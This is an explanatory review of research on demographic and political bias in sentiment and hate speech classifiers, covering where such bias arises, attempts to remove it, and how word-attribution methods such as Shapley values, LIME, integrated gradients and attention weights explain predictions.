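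MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy and the fewest label changes. Its confidence interval for the share of templates with different labels runs from 0 to 2.2%, so the result is compatible with no effect. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the four, had the second-largest gap for women.

A clearer instruction can create a new gap between groups without closing the old one. When Wang and Song added the test collection's definition of hate speech to the prompt, Hy4's extra misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which is within the margin of error, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition doesn't mention immigration status.

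Tests of bias in decisions appear to give conflicting results. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to the same scenarios with and without the person's race and gender. Adding these details shifted answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds for GPT-4.1 and 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The GPT-4.1 shift is not much smaller than the 4.53 difference between France and Afghanistan in the film example. By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment with applications for jobs, loans and medical care found no significant difference between groups after correction.

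Much of this conflict comes from what the two experiments measured. The 3.85 figure is an average of absolute changes, so shifts up and down both increase it. It also compares a scenario that states race and gender with one that doesn't, rather than one group with another. A model could change its answers a great deal between those scenarios and still treat all groups equally on average. A separate analysis did find that both models gave systematically more positive answers for some groups, but 3.85 is not the size of that difference.

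*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested six locally run models by having them choose between two first names to fill a gap in a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, gender had the strongest effect, followed by age, the popularity of the name and race. The models tended to avoid stereotypically male names, but the preference depended heavily on the sentence. This ranking may not apply to sentiment classification, where a model scores a text containing a name instead of choosing the name. In Choczyńska's headlines, for instance, gender had only a weak effect.

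### Dialect and the language of the writer

Dialect bias affects the people who write a text rather than the people it mentions. Most of the evidence for it comes from hate speech and toxicity detection. Wang and Song cite earlier studies in which classifiers too often wrongly flagged posts in African American Vernacular English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. These errors don't prove that sentiment classifiers make similar mistakes.

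In Wang and Song's own results, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless texts about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have adopted for use among themselves. When they kept only the templates that exist for all seven groups, the difference fell to 3.6 percentage points.

The problem may still be important despite this drop. Reclaimed slurs exist only for some groups, so a test that requires the same sentence for every group has to leave them out. That is the right choice for measuring how a model reacts to a group's name, but people who use reclaimed slurs in their posts would still have those posts flagged, and the test can't count those errors.

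Barriere and Cifuentes provide indirect evidence about sentiment. They machine-translated tweets into Basque and Māori, which they treat as unfamiliar to the sentiment model, and measured how unexpected each translated tweet was to the underlying language model. Unexpected tweets were more likely to get a negative score, with a correlation of 0.25 in Basque and 0.35 in Māori, compared with −0.11 in English. If a dialect is similarly unfamiliar, its speakers could get lower scores for text that is no more negative. However, poor translation could also make tweets seem both unexpected and negative, and neither language is a dialect of English.

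### Which patterns recur

The effects tend to be largest when the sentence contains little else. The almost empty sentences used by Mei and colleagues and in the film test produced large sentiment gaps, while real tweets produced much smaller ones. In the Polish study, the politicians' scores had a standard deviation of 4.35 points in neutral sentences but only 1.29 in politically charged ones. This is probably because words with a clear sentiment largely determine the score, whereas the name has more influence in a neutral sentence. Short templates may therefore overstate the effect on a typical product review. They are probably a better guide to factual news, where many sentences express no feeling.

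DistilBERT, the Twitter classifiers and GPT-4o-mini are also all sensitive to countries, but they rank them differently. India scored high in Géron's map of the film sentence, while Indian personal names got some of the worst results in the tweets. The two tests used different classifiers and different kinds of names, so the result of one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

Bias does not consistently rise or fall with a model's size or accuracy. In the political test, larger models were more accurate and more biased. But among the four classifiers that Mei and colleagues tested, SiEBERT had by far the smallest gap, even though it uses the large version of RoBERTa and is on average 15 percentage points more accurate than DistilBERT on varied texts. SiEBERT's developers fine-tuned it on 14 datasets instead of one, which might matter more than its size.

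Gender is the least consistent of all.

| Study | Model and texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad | 36 systems from 2018, template sentences | 22 scored women higher, 9 scored men higher |
| Seshadri and colleagues | RoBERTa, 40 reworded templates | 28 favoured men, 1 favoured women |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | Polish RoBERTa, politicians' names | Women scored 9.8 points higher, but there were only two |
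| Wang and Song | Four prompted models, hate speech | Three missed more hateful statements about women |

The first two studies used closely related sentences and data from the same competition, yet most of the older systems scored women higher and RoBERTa scored men higher. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on the model even when the tests are similar. A developer who raised a new classifier's scores for women based on another model's results could easily make its bias worse. A milder label also doesn't always benefit the group it describes. Higher sentiment scores for sentences about women may favor them, but a hate speech classifier that rates abuse of women as less serious leaves that abuse online.

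## Where the bias enters, and what happens when it is removed

A sentiment classifier can pick up a bias from its pretraining text, from the labelled examples used in fine-tuning, or from the opinions of the people who labelled them. Pretraining on many languages may add to the bias, and the size of the model and random choices during training can make it stronger or weaker. Two public classifiers usually differ in several of these ways, so comparing them rarely shows where a bias came from. Experiments are more useful when they change one factor and keep the others as constant as possible.

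### Classifiers with and without pretraining

In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on the same Amazon reviews in five languages: a linear word-count model that learned only from the reviews, and a BERT model pretrained on text in the same language. They then measured the average score gap between paired sentences, using 2,880 to 4,928 gender pairs per language.

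The linear models were the most biased in every language, for both gender and race, although the gender bias was often against men. Labelled reviews can therefore produce a bias without pretraining. The linear models were also much less accurate at choosing among the five sentiment labels.

| Language | F1, linear model | F1, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Chinese | 0.42 | 0.56 |
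| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| German | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The researchers suggest that the difference in bias may arise because a collection of labelled reviews is small. Suppose the word "Turkish" appears in only 20 reviews, and 15 of them are complaints about a product. A linear model will give the word a negative weight and apply it in every sentence. A pretrained model has processed the word in many other contexts, so those complaints should affect it less.

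The comparison doesn't isolate pretraining, however, because BERT also uses word order and context. A transformer trained from random weights on the reviews alone would separate the two effects, but the study didn't include one. Part of BERT's advantage also comes from gaps that cancel out in the average, since the German BERT model scored the minority sentence higher in more pairs than the linear model did. Its remaining errors were also milder, typically a change from neutral to negative rather than from very positive to very negative.

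The researchers saved 15 versions of each BERT model during fine-tuning and found no clear trend in bias from one to the next. This result gives developers no reason to expect that shorter or longer fine-tuning would reduce the bias.

### Moving a classifier between languages

Most languages have few labelled reviews, so a developer can pretrain a model on many languages, fine-tune it on English reviews, and then use it on Japanese text, for example. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, because the model receives no labelled examples in the language it will classify. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) tested whether this transfer also introduces bias by comparing three models for each language.

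| Model | Pretraining text | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| mono-T | The language tested | The language tested |
| mono-XLT | Many languages | The language tested |
| ZS-XLT | Many languages | English |

Developers would rarely build mono-XLT, but it is useful for separating the effects of the two stages. It differs from mono-T in its pretraining and from ZS-XLT in its labelled reviews. If the average score gaps were 0.04 for mono-T, 0.15 for mono-XLT and 0.17 for ZS-XLT, multilingual pretraining would account for 0.11 of the increase and the English reviews for 0.02.

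The cross-lingual models were usually more biased than the monolingual ones, sometimes much more. But the stage that caused the larger change varied.

| Bias and language | Main source of the change |
|---|---|
| Gender: Japanese, German, Spanish, English | Multilingual pretraining |
| Gender: Chinese | English reviews |
| Race or immigration: German | Multilingual pretraining |
| Race or immigration: Spanish | English reviews |
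| Race: Japanese, English | Little change between mono-T and ZS-XLT |

In German, multilingual pretraining caused a very large increase in bias, because mono-XLT often gave sentences about minorities the most negative label. In Chinese, the average gap was about as large for ZS-XLT as for mono-T, but in the opposite direction. Mono-T's labels usually moved by one step, while ZS-XLT's often jumped from one end of the scale to the other.

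The results for gender fit the researchers' prediction, which was based on grammar. In Spanish and German, other words in a sentence change form to match a noun's gender, which gives a model more information about gender. The researchers expected that mixing in such languages would increase gender bias in English, Chinese and Japanese, and that mixing in languages without this feature would reduce it in Spanish and German. All five languages changed as predicted, so Spanish and German are exceptions to the general finding that multilingual models are more biased. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would match the prediction 1 time in 32. However, the five results are not fully independent, because all the multilingual models start from the same pretrained model.

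On average, no model in any language showed racial bias in favour of the minority group. It is less clear why racial bias increased in some languages and not in others. The researchers suggest that languages may share a bias when their speakers have similar prejudices. Prejudice against Arabs exists in many Western countries, so text in other languages could add to a German model's bias against them, while English text probably contains little about prejudice against Okinawans in Japan.

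This design shows at which stage of training the bias changed more clearly than it shows why. The multilingual models had 179 million parameters instead of 110 million and a vocabulary about four times as large, and the researchers used a learning rate 100 times as high to train them. Any of these differences could have contributed to the change from mono-T to mono-XLT. The change from mono-XLT to ZS-XLT could reflect the amount of data as well as its language, because there were about ten times as many reviews in English as in each other language. For English, the language of the data stayed the same in that step.

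The two studies appear to disagree about whether pretraining reduces or increases bias because they make different comparisons. The first compares single-language BERT models with word-count models, and the second compares them with multilingual BERT models. In most tests, the single-language BERT models were less biased than either alternative. Pretraining can therefore be associated with less bias or more, depending on the text and the comparison. The multilingual models had far more training data, so more data does not guarantee less bias.

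### Random choices and model size

A number called the seed determines the random starting weights of the new label layer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained every model in the cross-lingual study with five seeds. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed stable, but bias on the test sentences varied substantially. The pretrained model, the labelled reviews and their order were the same in each run, so they can't explain the variation. Many settings of the weights seem to fit the reviews equally well but treat identity words differently.

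The researchers reduced this variation by taking the majority vote of the five models. A company normally uses a single model, which could be more biased than the five combined. The variation also makes comparisons between public classifiers less reliable, since each usually comes from a single training run. Some of the difference between DistilBERT and SiEBERT in the test of stigmatised conditions, for instance, could be due to chance.

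Size doesn't have a consistent effect even before fine-tuning. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, had pretrained models fill the gap in sentences such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer". They used 51 sentences and 60 occupations and calculated

score = average over occupations of | average over sentences of log₂(P(he) / P(she)) |.

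Here P(he) is the probability the model assigns to "he". A score of 0 means "he" and "she" are on average equally likely for every occupation, and a score of 1 means one is typically twice as likely as the other. The vertical bars remove the sign, so associating "nurse" with women can't cancel out associating "engineer" with men. The researchers repeated the test with "his" and "her". The table compares the smaller and larger versions of three models, including ALBERT, a BERT variant that uses the same parameters in every layer.

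| Model | he/she, smaller | he/she, larger | his/her, smaller | his/her, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.27 | 1.98 | 2.51 | 2.55 |
| RoBERTa | 1.64 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| ALBERT | 0.62 | 0.25 | 2.58 | 2.26 |

The larger BERT is more biased than the smaller one on both tests, while the larger ALBERT is less biased on both. For RoBERTa, whether the larger model is more biased depends on the pronoun. A developer can't predict from a model's size alone whether it will have a stronger gender bias.

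### Whether bias carries over from the pretrained model

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. If so, removing the bias once from a pretrained model would benefit every classifier built from it.

Mei and colleagues found a correlation that seems to support the hypothesis. Before testing sentiment classifiers on stigmatised conditions, they gave six pretrained models sentences such as "It is ___ for me to rent a room to someone who has depression". For each gap, they added up the probabilities of the words among the 50 most likely that expressed a negative attitude. On average, this total was 0.21 higher for stigmatised conditions than for the others. Across all 122 conditions, the pretrained models' average total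 had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of negative labels from the four sentiment classifiers (1 would be a perfect correlation).

But this correlation doesn't show that the classifiers got their bias from the pretrained models. Words such as "cancer" appear in unpleasant contexts in almost any collection of text, including labelled reviews. Two models trained separately on different texts would probably both associate cancer with negative words and marriage with positive ones, so their results would correlate across conditions even if neither had influenced the other. Mei and colleagues also averaged over models before calculating the correlation, so, as they acknowledge, it provides no evidence that bias passed from any particular model to its own classifier.

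The strong correlation across conditions does not appear across models when each classifier is matched with its pretrained model. DistilBERT had the smallest gap of the six pretrained models, 0.10, yet the classifier built from it had the largest gap of the four classifiers, 0.65. RoBERTa-large had the largest gap of the pretrained models, 0.28, while SiEBERT, which is based on it, had the smallest gap of the classifiers, also 0.28. Four classifiers are too few to show that the relationship across models is negative, particularly since only two of them have a neutral label.

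Jentzsch and Turan (2022), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, provide better evidence for the hypothesis because they varied the pretrained model and the training separately. They combined seven public BERT models with nine training conditions to make 63 classifiers for IMDb film reviews, then compared the scores for male and female versions of the same texts. Almost all the conditions produced a significant gender bias. They concluded that the bias came from the public BERT models, not the film reviews. According to Mei and colleagues' summary of the study, larger models with the same architecture were more likely to be biased, and attempts to remove the bias during fine-tuning did not eliminate it.

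This evidence is limited to gender and film reviews. The experiment can show that the choice of pretrained model matters, but it can't prove that stereotypes in the pretraining text are the reason, because public BERT models can also differ in size and vocabulary.

The results of Steed and colleagues point more towards the labelled examples. They found that reducing bias in a pretrained model may not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that improving the fine-tuning data is more promising. However, they did not dismiss pretraining. They also found that when a model had been pretrained, simple changes to how often things occurred together in the fine-tuning data were ineffective. One such change would be balancing how often a group's name appears with each label.

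*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one task with a method that reduces bias, then replaced the label layer and fine-tuned the model on another task without any such method. Some of the reduction in bias carried over. The tasks included hate speech detection and predicting people's occupations from short biographies. Perhaps the result differs from Steed and colleagues' because the first stage used labelled tasks, which may resemble the final task more closely than pretraining does. Neither study tested sentiment classifiers.

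A pretrained model's bias score may also not predict bias in the classifier built from it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite an earlier paper whose title states its conclusion, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021). Intrinsic metrics measure bias in the pretrained model itself, as the test using sentences about renting a room does, while application bias appears in the final task. If the two are unrelated, developers can't use intrinsic metrics to choose a fair starting model.

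Some of the conflicting evidence would make sense if a bias required both stages of training. SST-2 probably contains few examples that mention Afghanistan, but pretraining on other text could give "Afghanistan" a vector similar to those of words about war. Fine-tuning would then teach the classifier that grim words often go with a negative label, and the country would get a low score even if no labelled example mentioned it. A classifier can learn to score "lacklustre" as negative from examples of "dull" in the same way. Changing the labelled examples that name a country would do little to prevent this, while removing the association from the pretrained model might help only until fine-tuning created a similar one. This explanation of the film scores is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

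### Removing texts that name politicians

In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, another version of the Polish study of politicians' names, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the labelled examples by removing some of them. They found that 459 of the 7,999 training texts, just under 6%, named politicians in their test. They deleted these texts and retrained the model with the same settings.

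The table gives the predicted score, from 0 to 100, for a male politician's name on its own. The figures combine the published estimates for each party with the estimate for the governing coalition.

| Party or coalition | All training texts | Texts naming politicians removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zjednoczona Prawica (government) | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| Trzecia Droga | 51.1 | 53.2 |
| Koalicja Obywatelska | 51.2 | 51.0 |
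| Nowa Lewica | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Konfederacja | 51.6 | 52.2 |

The gap narrowed mostly because the scores of the government's politicians rose by about four points. The score for Koalicja Obywatelska, the main centrist opposition group, hardly changed. The model had evidently learned from the deleted texts to associate the government's politicians with negative sentiment.

Party and gender also explained less of the variation in scores after the change. The share fell from 66.5% to 42.1% for names alone, from 52.0% to 22.4% in neutral sentences and from 66.2% to 10.4% in politically charged sentences. None of the remaining party differences was significant at the 0.05 level. With only 22 politicians, though, a moderate bias could easily go undetected.

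It is less clear whether the bias came from the texts or from the people who rated them. The twenty annotators were all psychology students, and five of them rated each text. They were instructed to rate the emotion they read in a text, but Plisiecki and colleagues think the annotators' political views influenced the ratings. If an annotator rates a text about a politician they dislike slightly too low, the other words in the text can't account for the lower rating, so the model learns to associate it with the politician's name.

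The bias could also come from the texts themselves, if people wrote more negative things about the government. To check this, the researchers compared the model's score for each politician with the average rating of the texts naming that politician. The average rating explained little of the bias, which they took as evidence against this explanation. But the ratings would also include any annotator bias, so the result counts somewhat against both the texts and the annotators as the source. A better test would be to have people rate the same texts with the politicians' names hidden, then compare the two sets of ratings.

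The annotators' stated views don't settle the question either. Fifteen of the twenty answered two questions several months later. All fifteen agreed that gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish, but they were evenly split on whether the government should reduce income differences. Progressive social views alone wouldn't explain why the far-right Konfederacja scored higher than the left-wing Nowa Lewica.

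Some bias remained when the model scored names alone. One likely reason is that the training data still mentioned people connected with the politicians, such as Lech Kaczyński, the late president and twin brother of the governing party's leader. Associations from pretraining may also have contributed. Plisiecki and colleagues don't recommend deleting texts, because a developer can't find every indirect reference. The paper's main results compare the two models' bias but not their accuracy, so the deletion's effect on accuracy is unknown. The researchers suggest word lists as a politically safer alternative, but acknowledge that these would be far less accurate.

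### Swapping gender words in the training text

Deleting sentences about a group leaves a model with less to learn from. Counterfactual data augmentation keeps the sentences and adds a copy of each with the identity words swapped. For example, the training text would contain both "The manager was taken aback by her directness" and "The manager was taken aback by his directness".

Hossain and colleagues collected news sentences that contained both a gendered word and one of their 60 occupations. They made a copy of each with the gender swapped and continued pretraining the models on 6,000 to 7,000 sentences. They then fine-tuned the original and altered models on SST-2. The scores come from the same test of occupations and pronouns as before, and those for the altered models are averages over several runs.

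| Model and pronouns | Gender bias before | Gender bias after | SST-2 accuracy before | SST-2 accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, he/she | 1.27 | 0.08 | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| BERT-base, his/her | 2.51 | 0.36 | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| BERT-large, he/she | 1.98 | 0.15 | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| BERT-large, his/her | 2.55 | 0.47 | 92.6% | 93.2% |

For BERT-base, a score of 1.27 means that one pronoun was typically about 2.4 times as likely as the other. After the extra training, the ratio fell to about 1.06. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every case, and sometimes it increased.

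A few thousand balanced sentences therefore removed most of this association from a model pretrained on billions of words. This is good evidence that the association depends on the training text and isn't an unavoidable result of the architecture. However, the researchers chose training sentences that contained the same 60 occupations they used in the test, so the association may have weakened less for other occupations.

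The accuracy figures show that the altered models can still classify sentiment, but not that their scores became fairer. The researchers measured bias only by having the models fill in blanks in sentences about occupations. They did not test whether "My son feels devastated" and "My daughter feels devastated" got more similar scores after fine-tuning. Given Steed and colleagues' results, a developer shouldn't assume that the scores did.

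### Distilled models

Distillation, the method that produced DistilBERT, can also change a model's bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared standard and distilled versions of the classifiers in their cross-lingual study. On average, the distilled versions scored about one F1 point (out of 100) lower than the standard ones.

| Classifier | F1, standard | F1, distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.62 | 0.61 |
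| Chinese | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Multilingual, fine-tuned on English | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The average does not show the three-point loss in Chinese. The multilingual classifier's F1 comes from reviews on Amazon's US site, so it does not measure the classifier's accuracy in the other languages.

Distillation reduced racial bias in the cross-lingual models and tended to reduce gender bias in the single-language models. But it significantly increased gender bias in the cross-lingual models for German, Spanish and Chinese. A distilled model is therefore unlikely to simply copy a fixed share of its teacher's bias. A smaller model may lose some of the larger one's finer associations, but that wouldn't explain the increases.

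The researchers advise developers to consider compressed models even when they don't need to save computing power. That advice is reasonable only if developers also test the resulting model. The classifier whose scores for France and Afghanistan differ by 0.81 is built from a distilled model, and nobody can tell from that figure whether a full-sized BERT with the same fine-tuning would have produced a smaller or larger gap.

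### Switching off neurons

Retraining a model changes many parameters at once. Voria, Openja and colleagues (*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, 2026) instead tried to remove bias from BERT by switching off individual neurons, the units in its feed-forward networks. For each of 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs, they used a language model to write ten sentences with the group left out, such as "___ are often accused of lacking work ethic". They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's prediction of the missing group. In the pretrained models, only about one to three neurons per stereotype stood out.

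Next, the researchers set the roughly 13 to 20 neurons for each category of stereotype to zero. They measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as a model gives less probability to the expected word. The first column of figures is the increase in perplexity for the targeted stereotypes, and the second is the increase for stereotypes in other categories.

| Model | Targeted stereotypes | Other stereotypes |
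|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, lower-case text | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| BERT-large, text with capitals | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned for sentiment | 0.97 | 0.69 |

In BERT-base, the change disrupted predictions about the targeted stereotypes only slightly more than predictions about unrelated ones. The neurons therefore seem to do more than store a single stereotype each.

The increase in perplexity also doesn't prove that the model became less biased. After the change, the model was less likely to complete the sentence about work ethic with the expected group, "young people". But if it also became less likely to choose "old people", its preference between the two could be the same as before. A test of bias would have to compare both groups in the same sentence. Another weakness is that the material came from CrowS-Pairs, where earlier reviewers had found problems in nearly all the tests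 they sampled, although the researchers did check the extracted stereotypes by hand.

They also measured the effect on sentiment classification, using comments by software developers and users. The accuracy of the BERT-large model fine-tuned for this task was unchanged to three decimal places. The same model without fine-tuning lost 0.46, or 46 percentage points if accuracy runs from 0 to 1. The paper's discussion describes the changes across tasks as within 2–3%, but its average for sentiment, which combines the two models, is a fall of 0.23. Only the fine-tuned result matters in practice, since nobody would use a model for sentiment before it had learned the labels.

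The results suggest that fine-tuning changes how a model represents stereotypes. In BERT-large, the average number of neurons that stood out for each stereotype rose from 1.9 after pretraining to 4.9 after fine-tuning for sentiment. A developer who identified these neurons before fine-tuning might therefore miss some that matter afterwards.

The unchanged accuracy has two possible explanations. The neurons may contribute to stereotypes without being needed for sentiment, in which case switching them off would reduce bias without reducing accuracy. Or the fine-tuned classifier may hardly use them, in which case switching them off would leave its score gaps almost unchanged too. Voria and colleagues did not measure those gaps, so we can't tell from their experiment which explanation is correct.

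## Explaining a prediction by scoring its words

Unlike a linear word-count model, a transformer has no readable list of word weights. Attribution methods try to produce one for a single prediction by giving each word a number, called its attribution, that represents how much the word raised or lowered the score. Software usually shows these numbers as coloured highlights. The highlights may look sensible even when they are not faithful, meaning that they do not reflect what produced the prediction.

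The phrase "not bad" is long enough to show how the methods work and why they disagree. Suppose a classifier gives these positive scores, depending on which of the two words it receives:

| Words in the text | Positive score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | 0.7 |

### Deletion and Shapley values

The simplest method deletes one word at a time and measures how much the score falls. Deleting "not" from "not bad" lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.1, so "not" gets +0.6. Deleting "bad" lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4, so "bad" gets +0.3. These add up to 0.9, although the whole phrase scores only 0.2 higher than an empty text. The method counts the combined effect of the two words twice, because deleting either word removes it.

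Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this double counting. They treat the words as players who join a team one by one and give each word its average contribution over all possible orders. With two words there are two orders:

| Order | Contribution of "not" | Contribution of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" joins first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 |
| "bad" joins first | 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
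| Average | +0.25 | −0.05 |

The general formula for word i in a text of n words is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where S runs through every set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in it, and v(S) is the model's score when it receives only those words. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

The two methods differ on whether "bad" helped, and both calculations are correct. Deletion measures how the prediction would change if "bad" were removed from this phrase. The Shapley value also counts the effect of "bad" on its own, which is strongly negative. Readers can't tell from a red or green highlight which of these measurements it shows.

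Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued for Shapley values by showing that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers, added to a starting value, equal the model's output. A missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number doesn't fall.

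These properties don't determine how to represent a missing word. A program can delete it, replace it with a mask symbol or average over possible replacements, and each choice can change v(S). Lundberg and Lee average over replacements, usually treating the features as independent, which is a poor assumption for words in a sentence. The number of subsets also doubles with each added word. A sentence of 19 words, the average length in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has 524,288 subsets, so programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of them.

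### LIME

LIME approximates the classifier near one text with a linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, because it needs only the scores. It follows these steps:

1. Delete random words from the text to make many altered versions.
2. Run the classifier on each version.
3. Give each version a weight, π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
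4. Fit a linear model g to the scores and use its coefficients as the attributions.

If f is the classifier's score and z is an altered version, the fitting step minimises

sum over z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

The user also limits how many words can have a coefficient, so that the explanation stays readable.

For "not bad", suppose the full phrase has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.2. The best-fitting linear model is

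g = 0.15 + 0.39 × (1 if "not" is present) + 0.09 × (1 if "bad" is present).

LIME therefore gives "bad" a small positive attribution. If the weight of the empty text drops towards zero, the coefficients approach the deletion results, +0.6 and +0.3. Lundberg and Lee derived different weights that make the regression produce Shapley values. These weights force the linear model to match the classifier exactly on the full text and the empty text, and the coefficient for "bad" becomes −0.05. The sign of the attribution depends on the weighting, which most readers of the explanation never see.

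The linear model also predicts 0.63 for the full phrase, but the classifier gives it 0.70. No linear model can match all four scores, because the effect of "bad" depends on "not". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist when a classifier is highly non-linear even for small changes to the text. They suggested reporting how well the linear model fits, which would at least warn the user.

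### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients require access to the network's internals because they are built from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input number changes slightly, and the software that trains neural networks already computes it. But a plain gradient can miss an important word. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the score is high. A classifier that is almost certain of its label can have the same problem, since small changes to the numbers representing any word hardly change the probability.

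Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one. For each input number xᵢ, with baseline value x′ᵢ, the attribution is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here F is the model's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. For text, the recommended baseline sets every embedding to zero. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its embedding. The words' attributions add up to the score for the text minus the score for the baseline. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and the user can check that the attributions add up to approximately the difference in scores.

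A simplified version of "not bad" shows the calculation. Let n and b be the strengths of the two words, from 0 for absent to 1 for present, and let

F = 0.5 − 0.1n − 0.4b + 0.7nb.

This formula reproduces all four scores in the first table. The gradient for "bad", −0.4 + 0.7n, rises from −0.4 when both words are absent to +0.3 when both are fully present, so its average is −0.05. The average for "not" is +0.25. The plain gradients at the end of the path, +0.6 for "not" and +0.3 for "bad", match the deletion results.

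| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.90 |
| LIME, with the weights above | +0.39 | +0.09 | +0.48 |
| Shapley values | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, simplified model | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.20 |

Integrated gradients match the Shapley values here only because the formula is simple. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ. If a score is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients credit the whole score to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

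They also suspect that Shapley values can be misleading because the method runs the model on combinations unlike anything in its training. The criticism is fair, but integrated gradients have a similar weakness, since they run the model on embeddings that don't correspond to words. An all-zero embedding isn't a word, as they acknowledge, and neither is an embedding halfway between zero and "bad".

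### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are the easiest explanation to get, because the model has already calculated them. But BERT has 144 sets of them across its layers, so the user has to choose one set or average them all. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether "bad" raised or lowered the score.

Most of the early argument concerned a simpler design, a recurrent network with one attention layer on top. The network produces a vector h for each word, and the prediction is

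ŷ = σ(θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ)),

where the α's are the attention weights, θ is a learned vector and σ turns the result into a probability. It is tempting to read α₁ as the importance of the first word. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on several tasks, including the sentiment datasets SST and IMDb.

They first compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by deletion. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranges in the table cover texts predicted negative and positive.

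| Network and comparison | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, attention and gradients | 0.34–0.36 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Recurrent network, attention and deletion | 0.27–0.32 | 0.34 |
| Network without context, attention and gradients | 0.60–0.61 | 0.67–0.68 |

A τ of 0.34 means that the two rankings put 67% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Across all the tasks, gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either did with attention. A likely reason is that in a recurrent network, the vector at one word also contains information about its neighbours, so a high weight there may reflect a different word. In the last row, where the network processes each word separately, attention matches the gradients much better.

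Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and produced the same probability. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many other texts, they also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. They concluded that an attention heatmap can mislead readers about which words were responsible.

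Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, and the rest of the network has adapted to them. Jain and Wallace inserted weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. In addition, the average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and many different weighted averages of 179 vectors can lead to the same probability. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be one explanation even if it isn't the only one.

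"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether attention was needed by giving every word the same weight. F1 fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. SST is therefore a weak test for either side of the debate over whether attention explains predictions, since altering the weights can't matter much if the model scores almost as well without learning them.

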